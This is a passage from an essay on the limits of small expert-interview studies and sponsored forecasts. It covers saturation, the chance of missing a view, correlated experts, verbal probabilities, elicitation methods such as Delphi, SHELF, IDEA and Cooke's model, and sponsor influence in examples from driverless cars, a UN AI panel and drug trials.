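A dispute in 2026 shows how hard it is to agree on what disclosure requires. In February the UN General Assembly appointed 40 people to a new scientific panel that will report each year on the opportunities and risks of AI. The selection was far more open than in a commissioned study. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and no more than two members share a nationality. The UN also wanted members from the private sector, and Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) lists a research director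 at Google DeepMind and a scientist at a Microsoft lab among those appointed. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert whom Russia had nominated.

In July, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden published *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026). They objected that the report named the panel's funders but gave no amounts or conditions, and included no declarations of members' interests. They said this was "not evidence of capture". They also noted that the report gave most weight to advanced AI and catastrophic risk, which are research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. Because the panel did not explain how it chose its topics, they argued, readers cannot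 tell whether those risks are the most important or whether the membership decided the emphasis.

The UN says that members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, that they serve in a personal capacity, and that the UN does not review or approve their findings. Both sides can be right about the facts, because members can disclose their interests to the UN without the public seeing them. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them.

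Confidential disclosure can work if readers know that someone is checking the disclosures. The UN's AI panel is in a weaker position on this than the IPCC. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the founding resolution did not say how the panel would set its rules of procedure, whereas member governments decide the IPCC's rules, including its conflict-of-interest policy.

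One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, had herself served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. The article discloses this in a note at the end.

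## What ten or twenty interviews can show

Ten good interviews can turn up most of the main risks, obstacles and arguments a minister should know about before deciding. They are poor evidence of how common a view is among experts, and even weaker evidence that the view is correct. A study of ten or twenty people has these limits even when the researcher has chosen her experts carefully and disclosed their ties.

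A single expert can establish that a problem exists. If one engineer points out that a driverless taxi cannot help a passenger who faints, an official can check this regardless of how many other engineers would have raised it. But a claim that most engineers expect driverless taxis by 2030 depends on what the other engineers think.

### When new themes stop appearing

Interviewers who want the full range of considerations aim for saturation, the point at which further interviews bring up no new themes. Researchers often put that point at twelve interviews, a figure from Guest, Bunce and Johnson's *How Many Interviews Are Enough?* (2006). Their team interviewed 60 sex workers, 30 in Ghana and 30 in Nigeria, about how women discuss sex and how truthfully people answer researchers' questions about it. They then went through the transcripts six at a time and counted the codes, the labels analysts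 attach to each distinct idea. The first six Ghanaian interviews produced 80 of the 109 codes from all 30, and the first twelve produced 100, or 92%. The Nigerian interviews added only five codes, only one of them new in substance.

Common ideas came up soonest. Of the 36 codes that appeared most often across the 60 interviews, 34 came up in the first six. Of the 39 that appeared least often, seven had still not come up after twelve interviews. Missing rare ideas may not matter much in a study of shared experience, but in a study of a new technology, a rare idea may be a safety problem that only one specialist has noticed.

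Later researchers got similar numbers. Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, reviewed 16 tests on interview data and found that, apart from a few outliers, saturation came after 9 to 17 interviews. But nearly all the tests concerned health, most involved people with a lot in common, and none involved specialists discussing a new technology. One outlier, a study of themes across four countries, needed 20 to 40 interviews. In another study, nine interviews yielded 91% of the codes, but the researchers needed 16 to 24 to fully understand what people meant.

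The ten people BritainThinks interviewed about driverless cars had much less in common. Guest and colleagues warn that twelve interviews will probably be too few if the group is mixed or the subject is vague. They suggest interviewing twelve people from each group when comparing groups. BritainThinks compared five insiders with five outsiders.

Researchers claim saturation much more often than they demonstrate it. Hennink and Kaiser cite a review of 15 years of interview studies in health journals. Most authors gave no reason for their sample size, and those who claimed saturation never supported the claim with evidence from their own study. Even a true claim of saturation can be uninformative. The psychologists Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, point out that saturation is almost inevitable if the themes come from the interviewer's own questions. If a consultant asks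 everyone about safety, insurance and public opinion, and then reports those topics as the themes, all of them will have appeared in the first interview.

*Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* attributes a stricter rule to Francis and colleagues, under which researchers analyse perhaps ten interviews, carry out three more, and stop only if those three bring up nothing new. A study with ten interviews cannot pass that test, but its authors could still publish how many new themes each interview added. If the ninth and tenth were still adding several, readers would know that the list of themes was incomplete.

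Malterud, Siersma and Guassora (2016), in *Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies*, propose "information power" as an alternative to saturation. The more relevant information the participants hold, the fewer a study needs. The number depends on how narrow the study's aim is, how closely the participants match it, whether the researcher has an established theory, how good the conversations are, and whether the analysis examines a few cases in depth or compares many. On this view, eight insurance lawyers who talk at length about who pays after a driverless crash may be enough, while ten assorted people who each spend half an hour on the future of cars probably aren't.

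### The chance of missing a view

A simple formula gives a rough idea of what a small study could have missed. Suppose that a share *p* of all experts hold some view, that the researcher picks interviewees at random, and that anyone who holds the view mentions it. The chance that one interviewee does not hold it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of *n* interviewees holds it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of hearing it at least once is therefore

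1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of experts who hold the view | Chance of hearing it in 10 interviews | Chance of hearing it in 20 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 20% | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.999 | Almost 1 |

Ten interviews will almost certainly bring up any view that half the field holds, but they have about a one in three chance of missing a view held by one expert in ten. A researcher who wants a 95% chance of hearing that view needs 29 interviews. *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses* (Fugard and Potts, 2015) also gives 29, but for an 80% chance of hearing the view from at least two people, a sensible aim for anyone who doesn't want to base a theme on one remark.

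The formula overestimates the chance of hearing a view when some experts who hold it don't mention it. If only half of them do, a view held by 10% of the field will come up in about 5% of interviews, and the chance of hearing it at least once in ten interviews falls from 0.65 to 0.40. Interviewers can reduce this problem by asking each expert, near the end of the interview, about points that others have raised.

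The formula underestimates what a small study can find when the researcher looks for people likely to disagree. In *(I Can't Get No) Saturation*, van Rijnsoever (2017) simulated different ways of choosing interviewees and found that picking each one for the new information they could add took fewer interviews than picking at random. The tasks that Direct Line drew from its ten interviews did not include wheelchair access. A disability campaigner would almost certainly have raised it, while ten more engineers might never have mentioned it.

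Hennink and Kaiser object to using formulas like this to plan studies, because researchers rarely pick interviewees at random and cannot know in advance how common a view is. They say the calculations can lend a study a "misleading veil of scientific authenticity". This is a fair objection to using the formula to justify a sample size, but it has less force when a reader applies the formula to a finished report to see how easily ten interviews could have missed something.

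### When all ten agree

Readers can learn little from counting opinions when the researcher chose the panel for its range of views. Even if the panel were chosen at random, ten people would be too few to show how common a view is.

Suppose a researcher picks ten experts at random from a large field and all ten agree. If 69% of the field held their view, this would happen about 2.5% of the time, since 0.69¹⁰ is about 0.025. The usual 95% interval leaves out a 2.5% chance at each end, so the result is compatible with anything from 69% agreement to 100%. When all *n* people agree, the lower limit is 0.025 raised to the power 1/*n*.

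| Interviewees who agree | Share of the field that may agree (exact two-sided 95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% |
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 16 of 20 | 56% to 94% |
| 20 of 20 | 83% to 100% |

"Eight out of ten experts" sounds like a large majority, but it is compatible with a field in which most people disagree.

These intervals account only for chance and assume random sampling, which commissioned studies almost never use. If half the field holds a view, the chance that ten randomly chosen experts all hold it is about one in a thousand. If people who hold the view are three times as likely to end up on the panel, because the sponsor knows more of them or because they are keener to talk, that chance rises to about one in eighteen. Nobody can correct for this bias afterwards, because the true ratio is unknown.

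Even within the panel, open interviews do not reliably show how many people think a point is important, because, as Guest and colleagues note, someone who thinks so may not mention it.

### How many independent experts a panel is worth

Agreement among ten people is evidence that a view is correct only if they reached it separately. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much information is lost when they did not.

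Suppose that *n* experts each estimate the same quantity, such as the cost of a driverless taxi ride in 2035. Their errors average zero, each error has the same variance *s*² (a measure of how far estimates typically fall from the truth), and any two experts' errors have a correlation of *r*. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. The variance of the error in the panel's average estimate is

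*s*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

For *m* independent experts it would be *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts, which is how many independent experts the panel is worth:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. Twenty are equivalent to about 1.9, and no panel can exceed two, because the result approaches 1/*r* as *n* grows. Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person, which is why it helps in forecasting tournaments, but it leaves the errors that everyone shares.

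A correlation of 0.5 is plausible. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. They also cite figures from 0.76 to 0.97 for experts in medicine, economics and sport. Correlations between forecasts can overstate the problem, though, since good forecasters agree partly because they are right.

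Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, looked instead at where the true value fell within each expert's stated range. Across 40 structured elicitations, each with at least ten experts, the average correlation between experts was 0.39. At that correlation, the formula makes ten experts equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. This figure is rough because Cooke's measure isn't exactly the correlation of errors that the formula requires.

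No one can calculate the correlation between experts' judgments in an interview study that collected no numbers, but its causes are easy to recognise. Broomell and Budescu point to shared data, similar training and experts' knowledge of one another's opinions. People who work on driverless cars see the same demonstrations, read the same published test results and meet at the same conferences. If several also work for the sponsor's partners, they may share a reason to be optimistic.

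Adding similar experts to a panel helps very little, as Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) also found in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* Broomell and Budescu describe Hogarth's earlier finding that adding an expert who thinks differently from the others can be better than adding the one with the best individual record. A panel of nine engineers may therefore gain more from a regulator than from a tenth engineer, even if the regulator is a slightly worse forecaster.

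This also helps explain why careful structured elicitations are often small. According to *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of elicitation in clinical trials, the common protocols recommend 4 to 10 experts, because larger groups are harder to manage and each person's answers may be worse.

### The word "consensus"

Ten interviews cannot show that experts in general agree, or that they are probably right. Many listeners will have drawn both conclusions when Paul Geddes of Direct Line spoke of a "clear consensus from the experts".

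Cooke found that agreement among experts did not predict how well their panel performed. Experts who agreed more with their colleagues tended to be more accurate on panels that were accurate overall, and less accurate on panels that were not.

Cooke cites the historian Naomi Oreskes, who argues that a scientific consensus deserves trust when it has come through rigorous peer review. In that case people have spent years trying to prove each other wrong, which does not happen when ten people talk separately to a consultant.

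Small samples can also be enough when people are reporting what they already know. Guest and colleagues cite a calculation by Romney, Batchelder and Weller that as few as four people can provide extremely accurate information if they know the subject very well and answer independently. Four motor insurance lawyers could reliably explain who has to pay for a crash under the current law. But nobody has that kind of knowledge of when driverless taxis will reach Leeds, so the calculation does not apply to forecasts.

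Ten interviews can support the statement "All ten people we interviewed, five of them from industry, thought the technology was well advanced", but not "there is a clear consensus".

### The case against counting

Many qualitative researchers would say that most of these calculations apply the wrong standard. Braun and Clarke, in *(Mis)conceptualising themes, thematic analysis, and other problems*, reject the idea behind Fugard and Potts' formula that themes already exist in the data, waiting to be found. They argue that researchers create themes from the data, using skill and judgment. On this view, how often people mention something is only one sign of its importance, and a bigger sample can make the work worse by leaving less time to think about each interview.

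This defence holds when the aim is to understand how people reason. A survey of a thousand insurers might show that 60% are reluctant to cover driverless taxis, while a dozen long interviews could reveal that they fear a single software fault causing hundreds of crashes at once. That explanation is useful whatever percentage of insurers would give it.

The defence is weaker when a minister wants a complete list of problems. A taxi that cannot take a wheelchair has that fault whether or not a researcher builds a theme around it. A study can therefore miss the fault, and it is reasonable to ask how likely that is.

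The defence also does not cover a consultant who writes that "most experts expect" something. That is a claim about a population, and someone who says statistical standards do not apply to her interviews cannot draw statistical conclusions from them. Braun and Clarke's argument also assumes much more analysis than many commissioned studies contain. They criticise reports that summarise what people said on each topic and call the summaries themes, and a consultant working quickly through a question guide is likely to write up ten interviews that way.

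## How questions and methods of combining answers change the result

An expert's remark can change a good deal between the interview and publication. Suppose an engineer says, "It's likely we'll see driverless taxis in a few British cities by 2030, if the permits come through." The analyst files this under "arrival dates" and reports it under the heading "Driverless taxis are close", and a press officer announces that experts expect driverless taxis by 2030. The announcement leaves out the word "likely", the limit to a few British cities and the condition about permits. It also leaves out the interviewer's question, which may have introduced the year 2030.

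### The question

People tend to stay close to a number they have just heard, which psychologists call anchoring. If an interviewer asks "Will there be driverless taxis by 2030?", the expert will probably argue for or against 2030. "When will they arrive?" removes the date but still assumes that they will arrive. "When, if ever, do you expect a company to carry paying passengers in a British city with nobody at the wheel?" avoids both problems. BritainThinks's prompt about where things would "optimistically" be by 2020 gave experts a date and steered them towards optimism.

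*Forecasting the Results of Experiments* describes a trial in which people predicted the results of three economics studies. The researchers randomly varied the units, the reference values shown, and whether people typed a number or moved a slider. Most of these changes made little difference, but people gave higher forecasts when the slider covered a wider range.

Background papers can steer experts too. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* warns that experts who receive a summary of the literature beforehand may rely mainly on that summary.

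Experts can also misread a question, or answer one they know little about. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* covers a study of two flame retardants in which participants raised both problems. They thought misunderstood questions might have influenced the answers. They also wanted a box for "I don't know" or "out of my expertise", which they considered very different from "very low confidence". Without that box, guesses on subjects outside a participant's field, such as an engineer's guess about insurance law, are counted as expert opinion.

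Researchers can sometimes avoid asking experts for a forecast. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* notes that experts have done poorly at estimating the future costs of new energy technologies. Sievert and colleagues (2024) instead asked experts how complex a technology's design is and how much engineers must customise it. They used the record of technologies with similar ratings to estimate how fast its cost would fall. When they checked this method against wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, their projected ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83 to 100%. The check was retrospective, so hindsight may have helped, but the approach makes sense because an engineer probably knows more about how much work it takes to prepare a driverless car for a new city than about when the car will arrive there.

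### What "likely" means

Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed studies in which patients, students and other members of the public put numbers on words that express probability.

| Word | Average meaning | Lowest and highest study averages | Range of individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 7% to 21% | 0% to 80% |
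| Unlikely | 18% | 13% to 27% | 0% to 85% |
| Possible | 43% | 37% to 62% | Not reported |
| Probable | 70% | 66% to 74% | 20% to 100% |
| Likely | 72% | 66% to 94% | Not reported |
| Very likely | 84% | 75% to 93% | 20% to 100% |

On average, stronger expressions of likelihood correspond to higher probabilities, but a minister hears one expert at a time, and an expert who says "very likely" may mean anything from 20% to 100%.

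Professionals also differ in what they take "likely" to mean. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took it to mean 50% or less. One thought that "triggering is likely" meant that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. This may be because a 10% chance of an avalanche is high compared with the usual risk. Similarly, an engineer who has watched most new products fail might call a 30% chance of success "likely".

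According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, reviews mostly find that each person uses words like "likely" consistently, but that different people mean different things by them. Some studies dispute the consistency. If each person is consistent, an interviewer can remove much of the ambiguity by asking, "When you say likely, what percentage do you have in mind?"

Several official bodies have tried to standardise probability words by assigning them numerical ranges. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares their scales, in which "likely" means 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66–100% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60–90% at NATO. Few readers know these definitions, and according to EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, showing people the conversion table makes their interpretations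 only slightly more consistent. Putting the numbers next to the word works better. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) compared ways of presenting the US intelligence agencies' scale in an experiment with 924 people. Readers' interpretations matched the scale 66% of the time when the text gave the range in brackets after each phrase, against 32% when it gave no numbers.

Philip Tetlock says in Harvard Kennedy School's *how should policymakers use forecasting* that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%. He says high-status experts gain little from giving a more exact number, because they could lose that status if it is wrong.

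The engineer's condition also changes the probability. If he gives a 60% chance that the permits arrive in time and an 80% chance that the taxis follow once the permits arrive, he puts the chance of taxis by 2030 at 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. He can honestly say "likely, if the permits come through" while thinking that taxis by 2030 are slightly less likely than not.

### From transcript to summary

The analyst could just as well have put the engineer's remark under the heading "Permits will decide the date". Both headings fit what he said, but this one would lead an official to look at the permit process instead of expecting taxis.

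Summarising then removes the differences between experts. If ten people give dates from 2027 to "never", and most are near 2030, an analyst with room for only one sentence will probably write "around 2030". She will also be tempted to give the best-known person the most space, which Burgman (2026) calls the status effect in a talk. According to Hanea and colleagues, research has found no correlation between how well people judge uncertain facts and their credentials or their peers' recommendations.

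A second analyst could sort the transcripts without seeing the first one's themes, and the experts could check the summary of their own remarks. Braun and Clarke would object that skilled analysts may properly arrive at different themes, but that objection does not apply to whether the engineer attached a condition to the date he gave.

Formal studies can also be unclear about how they collected experts' judgments. *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment*, a review of elicitations about how long patients will live after treatment, found one appraisal that did not make clear how the experts made their individual judgments or how their uncertainty was recorded.

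### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

An interview summary combines experts' answers by a rule that nobody has stated. Researchers have developed several methods that make the rule explicit.

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s and 1960s, according to the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010). The experts never meet. In the textbook version, they first say in their own words which developments matter, and the facilitator turns their replies into a questionnaire. Each expert then gives estimates, and the facilitator sends everyone the group's median and the range containing the middle half of the answers. Experts can revise their estimates, and those outside that range may have to give anonymous reasons. The rounds continue until the answers settle.

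*Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001) reports that, in practice, organisers usually start with a ready-made questionnaire, seldom repeat it more than once or twice, and often ask only for a single figure, such as the date by which an event has a 50% chance of happening. These shortcuts leave out the experts' reasons, which are the main thing that could justify a change of mind.

Japan has run Delphi surveys on science and technology since 1971. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba found that experts' opinions converged when they were asked the same questions again, especially about when developments would happen. The expected date moved two or three years later for about 20% of the topics, and the spread of dates narrowed for about half. Experts may converge because they have learned something or because they prefer not to stand out, and a narrower spread doesn't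 show which.

Hanea and colleagues advise against weighting experts' answers by self-ratings, peer ratings or citation counts. *Past speculations of the future* cites an analysis of German and Austrian Delphi surveys in which the experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable tended to be more optimistic, so weighting by self-ratings would probably have made the forecasts more hopeful.

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, has the experts talk to one another:

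1. The experts review the evidence, and each privately writes down a range and the probabilities within it.
2. The facilitator shows everyone the results, and the experts explain their differences.
3. The group agrees on one probability distribution, usually by asking what a rational outsider would believe after hearing the discussion.

If the experts cannot agree, later versions of SHELF allow an average.

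IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

1. Each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the range contains the truth.
2. The facilitator shows the group everyone's answers, and they discuss the evidence and the reasons for disagreement without seeking consensus.
3. Each expert privately answers again.
4. The analyst combines the second answers mathematically.

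Both methods require a private first answer, because a senior or forceful person who speaks first can sway the others. Discussion afterwards gives experts evidence they lacked and exposes misread questions. It also makes their errors more alike, so a panel that provided as much information as two independent experts before the discussion may provide less afterwards.

Because IDEA records a second private answer, researchers can check whether discussion helped. Hanea and colleagues report that experts in a few IDEA studies mostly kept their first answers unless they heard a good reason to change them, and that discussion usually improved the group's judgment. The evidence for SHELF is more limited. In one study with three experts, the agreed distribution was better than any expert's first estimate.

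In both Morgan's method and IDEA, experts give the extremes before their best guess. *The effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* tested this order in three experiments with 550 people. The order made no significant difference to the accuracy of the best guess in eight of nine tests, and none to how well calibrated the ranges were. The participants were not experts judging their own field, so the order may still help there, and the range is worth having even if it doesn't.

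### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke treats each expert's statement of uncertainty as a hypothesis to test against data. The paper *Expert Elicitation* describes the two sets of questions his method uses. Target questions are what the client wants answered. Seed questions, also called calibration questions, come from the same field and have answers that the researcher knows or will soon learn, but the experts do not know.

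For every question, each expert gives three values, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below. These quantiles divide the possible answers into four ranges with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If an expert is perfectly calibrated, her four ranges should contain, on average, 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 of the true answers to ten seed questions.

| | Below her 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above her 95% value |
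|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Expert A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Expert B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The researcher measures the gap with the statistic

2 Σ *O* ln(*O*/*E*)

where *O* is the observed number in each range, *E* is the expected number, and Σ means adding up the four results. For Expert A this is 2 × (3 ln 6 + 2 ln 0.444 + 2 ln 0.444 + 3 ln 6), or about 15. The researcher compares it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard table of how large such gaps get by chance. This gives a p-value of about 0.002, the approximate chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. Cooke calls the p-value her *statistical accuracy*. Expert B's statistic is about 0.9, and her statistical accuracy is about 0.83.

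Expert A's ranges are far too narrow. Six of the ten true answers fell outside ranges she was 90% sure of, when she should have expected one. A perfectly calibrated expert would miss six or more about once in 7,000 such tests. Real experts can do even worse. According to Resources, the magazine of the research institute RFF, some experts' 90% ranges have less than a 10% chance of containing the truth.

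Accuracy alone would reward experts for vague answers, so Cooke also scores *information*, meaning how far an expert narrows the possibilities down. The researcher takes a scale slightly wider than all the experts' answers and the true value, and works out what share of it each of the expert's four ranges covers. Her information on that question is

Σ *p* ln(*p*/*w*)

where *p* is the probability of a range (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 or 0.05) and *w* is its share of the scale. If the scale runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15, while one who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores about 0.23. The researcher averages these scores over the questions.

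Each expert's weight is proportional to her statistical accuracy times her information. Suppose Expert A averages 1.15 for information and Expert B only 0.23. If Expert A's product is about 0.002 and Expert B's about 0.19, Expert B would get 99% of the weight in a panel of two, although her ranges are much wider. The researcher can also set a minimum accuracy, below which an expert gets no weight. Expert A's accuracy would fall below the common statistical threshold of 0.05.

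The researcher then uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the target questions, rather than the ends of their ranges. If one expert is 90% sure of 10 to 20 and another of 80 to 90, averaging the ends with equal weights gives 45 to 55, which both consider unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps most of the probability in the two original ranges.

Experts may opt out of calibration questions, as one did in an RFF elicitation described in *The Social Cost of Carbon*. The researchers could therefore include that expert's answers only in combinations that gave everyone equal weight.

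### Does weighting by performance work?

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared ways of combining a panel's answers into a single forecast. Their baseline was the simplest method, an equally weighted average of the experts' middle estimates.

| Method | Improvement on the baseline |
|---|---|
| Average the experts' whole distributions equally, then take the middle | 29% |
| Average the experts' middle estimates, weighted by performance | 43% |
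| Average the whole distributions, weighted by performance, then take the middle | 58% |

The first row needs no seed questions. Half of the largest improvement came simply from asking experts for ranges and using them.

The gain from weighting is harder to establish, because researchers often use the same seed questions to set the weights and to test the result, which favours the experts who happened to do well on them. In 2017 Colson and Cooke published what Hanea and colleagues call the largest analysis of the problem. When they used the same questions for both purposes, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of 33 studies.

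Robert Clemen had already challenged such results in 2008. He left out one seed question at a time, used the rest to set the experts' weights, and tested the combined answer on the missing question. He found no clear advantage for performance weighting. Cooke replied that this test is biased against his method, because leaving out a question raises the weight of the experts who did worst on it, and the researcher then tests the combination on that same question.

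Colson and Cooke instead set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the other 20%, for every possible split. Performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that multiplies statistical accuracy by information. If the methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable to performance weighting would happen about once in 1,500 times. Performance weighting scored higher because its forecasts were about twice as informative, although their statistical accuracy was about 75% of that of equal weighting. A client who mainly fears overconfidence could reasonably prefer equal weights.

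Even this test covers only seed questions. The answers to target questions usually arrive years later or never, and Hanea and colleagues say that true out-of-sample tests are very rare. Cooke's method assumes that people who judge known quantities well also judge unknown ones well. That is plausible when both concern the reliability of similar valves, but doubtful when the seeds are last year's test mileages and the target is how many people will ride in driverless taxis in 2035. Cooke and his collaborators also did most of the validation work themselves.

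Seed questions are useful even when weighting brings no gain, because they let a client check whether the panel's ranges are trustworthy. A SHELF panel that doesn't use seed questions lacks this check.

### Briefing experts on what lies outside their field

Better scoring cannot supply knowledge that none of the experts has. In 2021 Morgan, with Savage, Davis and Fischhoff, proposed combining the judgments of technical experts with those of people who study how technologies spread and how governments regulate them, alternating between the two groups over several rounds. They cited evidence that experts' forecasts of the cost and performance of technologies are often inaccurate and overconfident, and they noted that a technology's future also depends on policy, economics and social attitudes.

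This goes further than splitting a question between engineers and officials, because each group would also learn from the other. Engineers might widen their ranges after hearing from specialists in licensing and insurance what could delay a driverless taxi service. The specialists might change their view of the permits after learning which parts of the software are still weak.

In a pilot study, some forecasters received briefings on policy, economic and social factors, and others received no help. The briefed forecasters gave wider ranges, though not necessarily more accurate ones. The pilot did not test the exchange between two groups of experts.

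*Health Opportunity Costs* describes a health study that came closer to the full design. Clinicians gave their judgments first, and the researchers showed charts of those judgments to policy experts, who then answered with the same tool. The clinicians did not see the policy experts' answers, so they could not revise their own in response.

### Cheap improvements to an interview study

A consultant with ten interviews to do can use some of these methods without running a full elicitation. The first step is to break the sponsor's big question into smaller ones whose answers can later be checked. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, did this for the future of relations between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley. Its researchers used interviews to divide the subject into parts that people could forecast, then collected forecasts from the interviewees and a wider crowd.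 For driverless cars, one such question might be "Will a company carry paying passengers in Britain with nobody at the wheel by 31 December 2028?" Another might be how many of its vehicles will be on the road that day.

The expert would answer the first question with a percentage, and the second with a lowest plausible number, a highest plausible number and a best guess. "I don't know" would be allowed for both. Three or four questions would take about ten minutes.

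The consultant should collect these numerical forecasts by email before each interview. Experts interviewed separately can't sway one another directly, but she can carry opinions between them, especially if she asks each person about points others have raised. This won't affect forecasts she already has in writing.

After the last interview, the interviewer can send all ten experts a table of the anonymized answers and the main reasons for them, and invite the experts to revise their own. Publishing the first and revised answers side by side would let readers see how far the experts disagreed and what changed their minds.

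Seed questions take more work, because someone has to find about ten with reliable answers that the experts do not already know, and busy experts may dislike sitting a test. Most small studies will probably do without them, and their reports should then state that nobody has checked the experts' calibration.

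## What the sponsor can change

Even if a consultant asks her experts for percentages, collects their answers in writing and lets them correct her summary, the company that paid for the study still owns it. The company can influence the study at six points, and readers can see that influence much more easily at some points than at others.

| Decision | What the sponsor can do | What readers can find out |
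|---|---|---|
| Topic | Pay for the question that suits it and leave others unstudied | The stated purpose, but not the questions the sponsor turned down |
| Questions | Suggest or approve the prompts | Any slant in the prompts, if the report includes the question guide |
| Experts | Supply names or veto them | Who took part and, with some searching, their ties to the sponsor, but not who was left out |
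| Analysis | Comment on drafts and ask for themes to be dropped | Almost nothing without the transcripts or earlier drafts |
| Wording | Write the headline, the foreword and the press release | Differences between the press release and the full report, if both are public |
| Publication | Delay the study or keep it private | Nothing, unless someone leaks it |

Readers of Direct Line's study of driverless cars could see the questions and the experts, but disclosure does little to show how a sponsor influenced the choice of topic or the decision to publish. The cover shows who paid, but not whether the company considered a study of what would happen to taxi drivers and decided against it. If a company commissions three studies and publishes only the most flattering, readers get a misleading picture even if that study was done honestly.

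A sponsor can also influence a study without giving any instructions. A consultant who hopes for another contract can usually guess which findings the client would like, and neither of them would then have anything to disclose.

### Intel's "passenger economy"

In 2017 the chip maker Intel, which hoped to supply computing and communications technology for driverless vehicles, hired the research firm Strategy Analytics to write about the economics of these vehicles. Lanctot (2017) wrote in *Accelerating the Future* that his firm was to "validate the hypothesis" that a "passenger economy" based on them was on the horizon and had massive economic potential.

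People in business research sometimes say "validate" when they mean "test", so the phrase proves little by itself. A better check is whether any result could have counted against the hypothesis, which is hard to imagine given how Strategy Analytics built its forecast. It assumed the arrival of Level 5 vehicles, by far the most doubtful part, by starting from its own sales forecast, in which they begin to spread around the world in 2035 and make up nearly half of all vehicles sold by 2050. It then estimated how many of them would carry paying passengers or freight, how often and at what price. This produced a market worth US$7 trillion a year in 2050, more than the projected 2017 economies of Japan and Brazil combined.

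The report's estimate of lives saved works the same way. About 1.3 million people die on the world's roads each year. Lanctot assumed that driverless vehicles would prevent 5% of accidents between 2035 and 2045, and arrived at 585,000 lives saved, a figure he called conservative. To estimate the money saved over the same decade, he assumed that the vehicles would cut the cost of accidents by only 1%, which gave US$234 billion. He derived neither percentage from data, and using 1% for both would have reduced the first figure to 117,000 lives.

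Lanctot explained all this. In his method section, he acknowledges that forecasting so far ahead is extremely challenging, describes the result as "one particular scenario", and charts three paths for the production of Level 5 vehicles, called standard, accelerated and delayed. But in the key findings near the front, he gives one total and writes that the technology "will enable" a US$7 trillion economy. Although Intel could reasonably want to know how large the market might become if the cars arrived, a reader who saw only the headline would think the researchers had also examined whether the cars would arrive.

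### What sponsorship does to drug trials

Medicine has the best measurements of how sponsors affect research. In 2017 Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, updated its review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. The review covers 75 papers that each compared industry-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. It reports the differences as risk ratios. A ratio of 1 means that something happened equally often in both groups, and 1.27 means that it happened 1.27 times as often in the industry group.

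| Outcome, industry-sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

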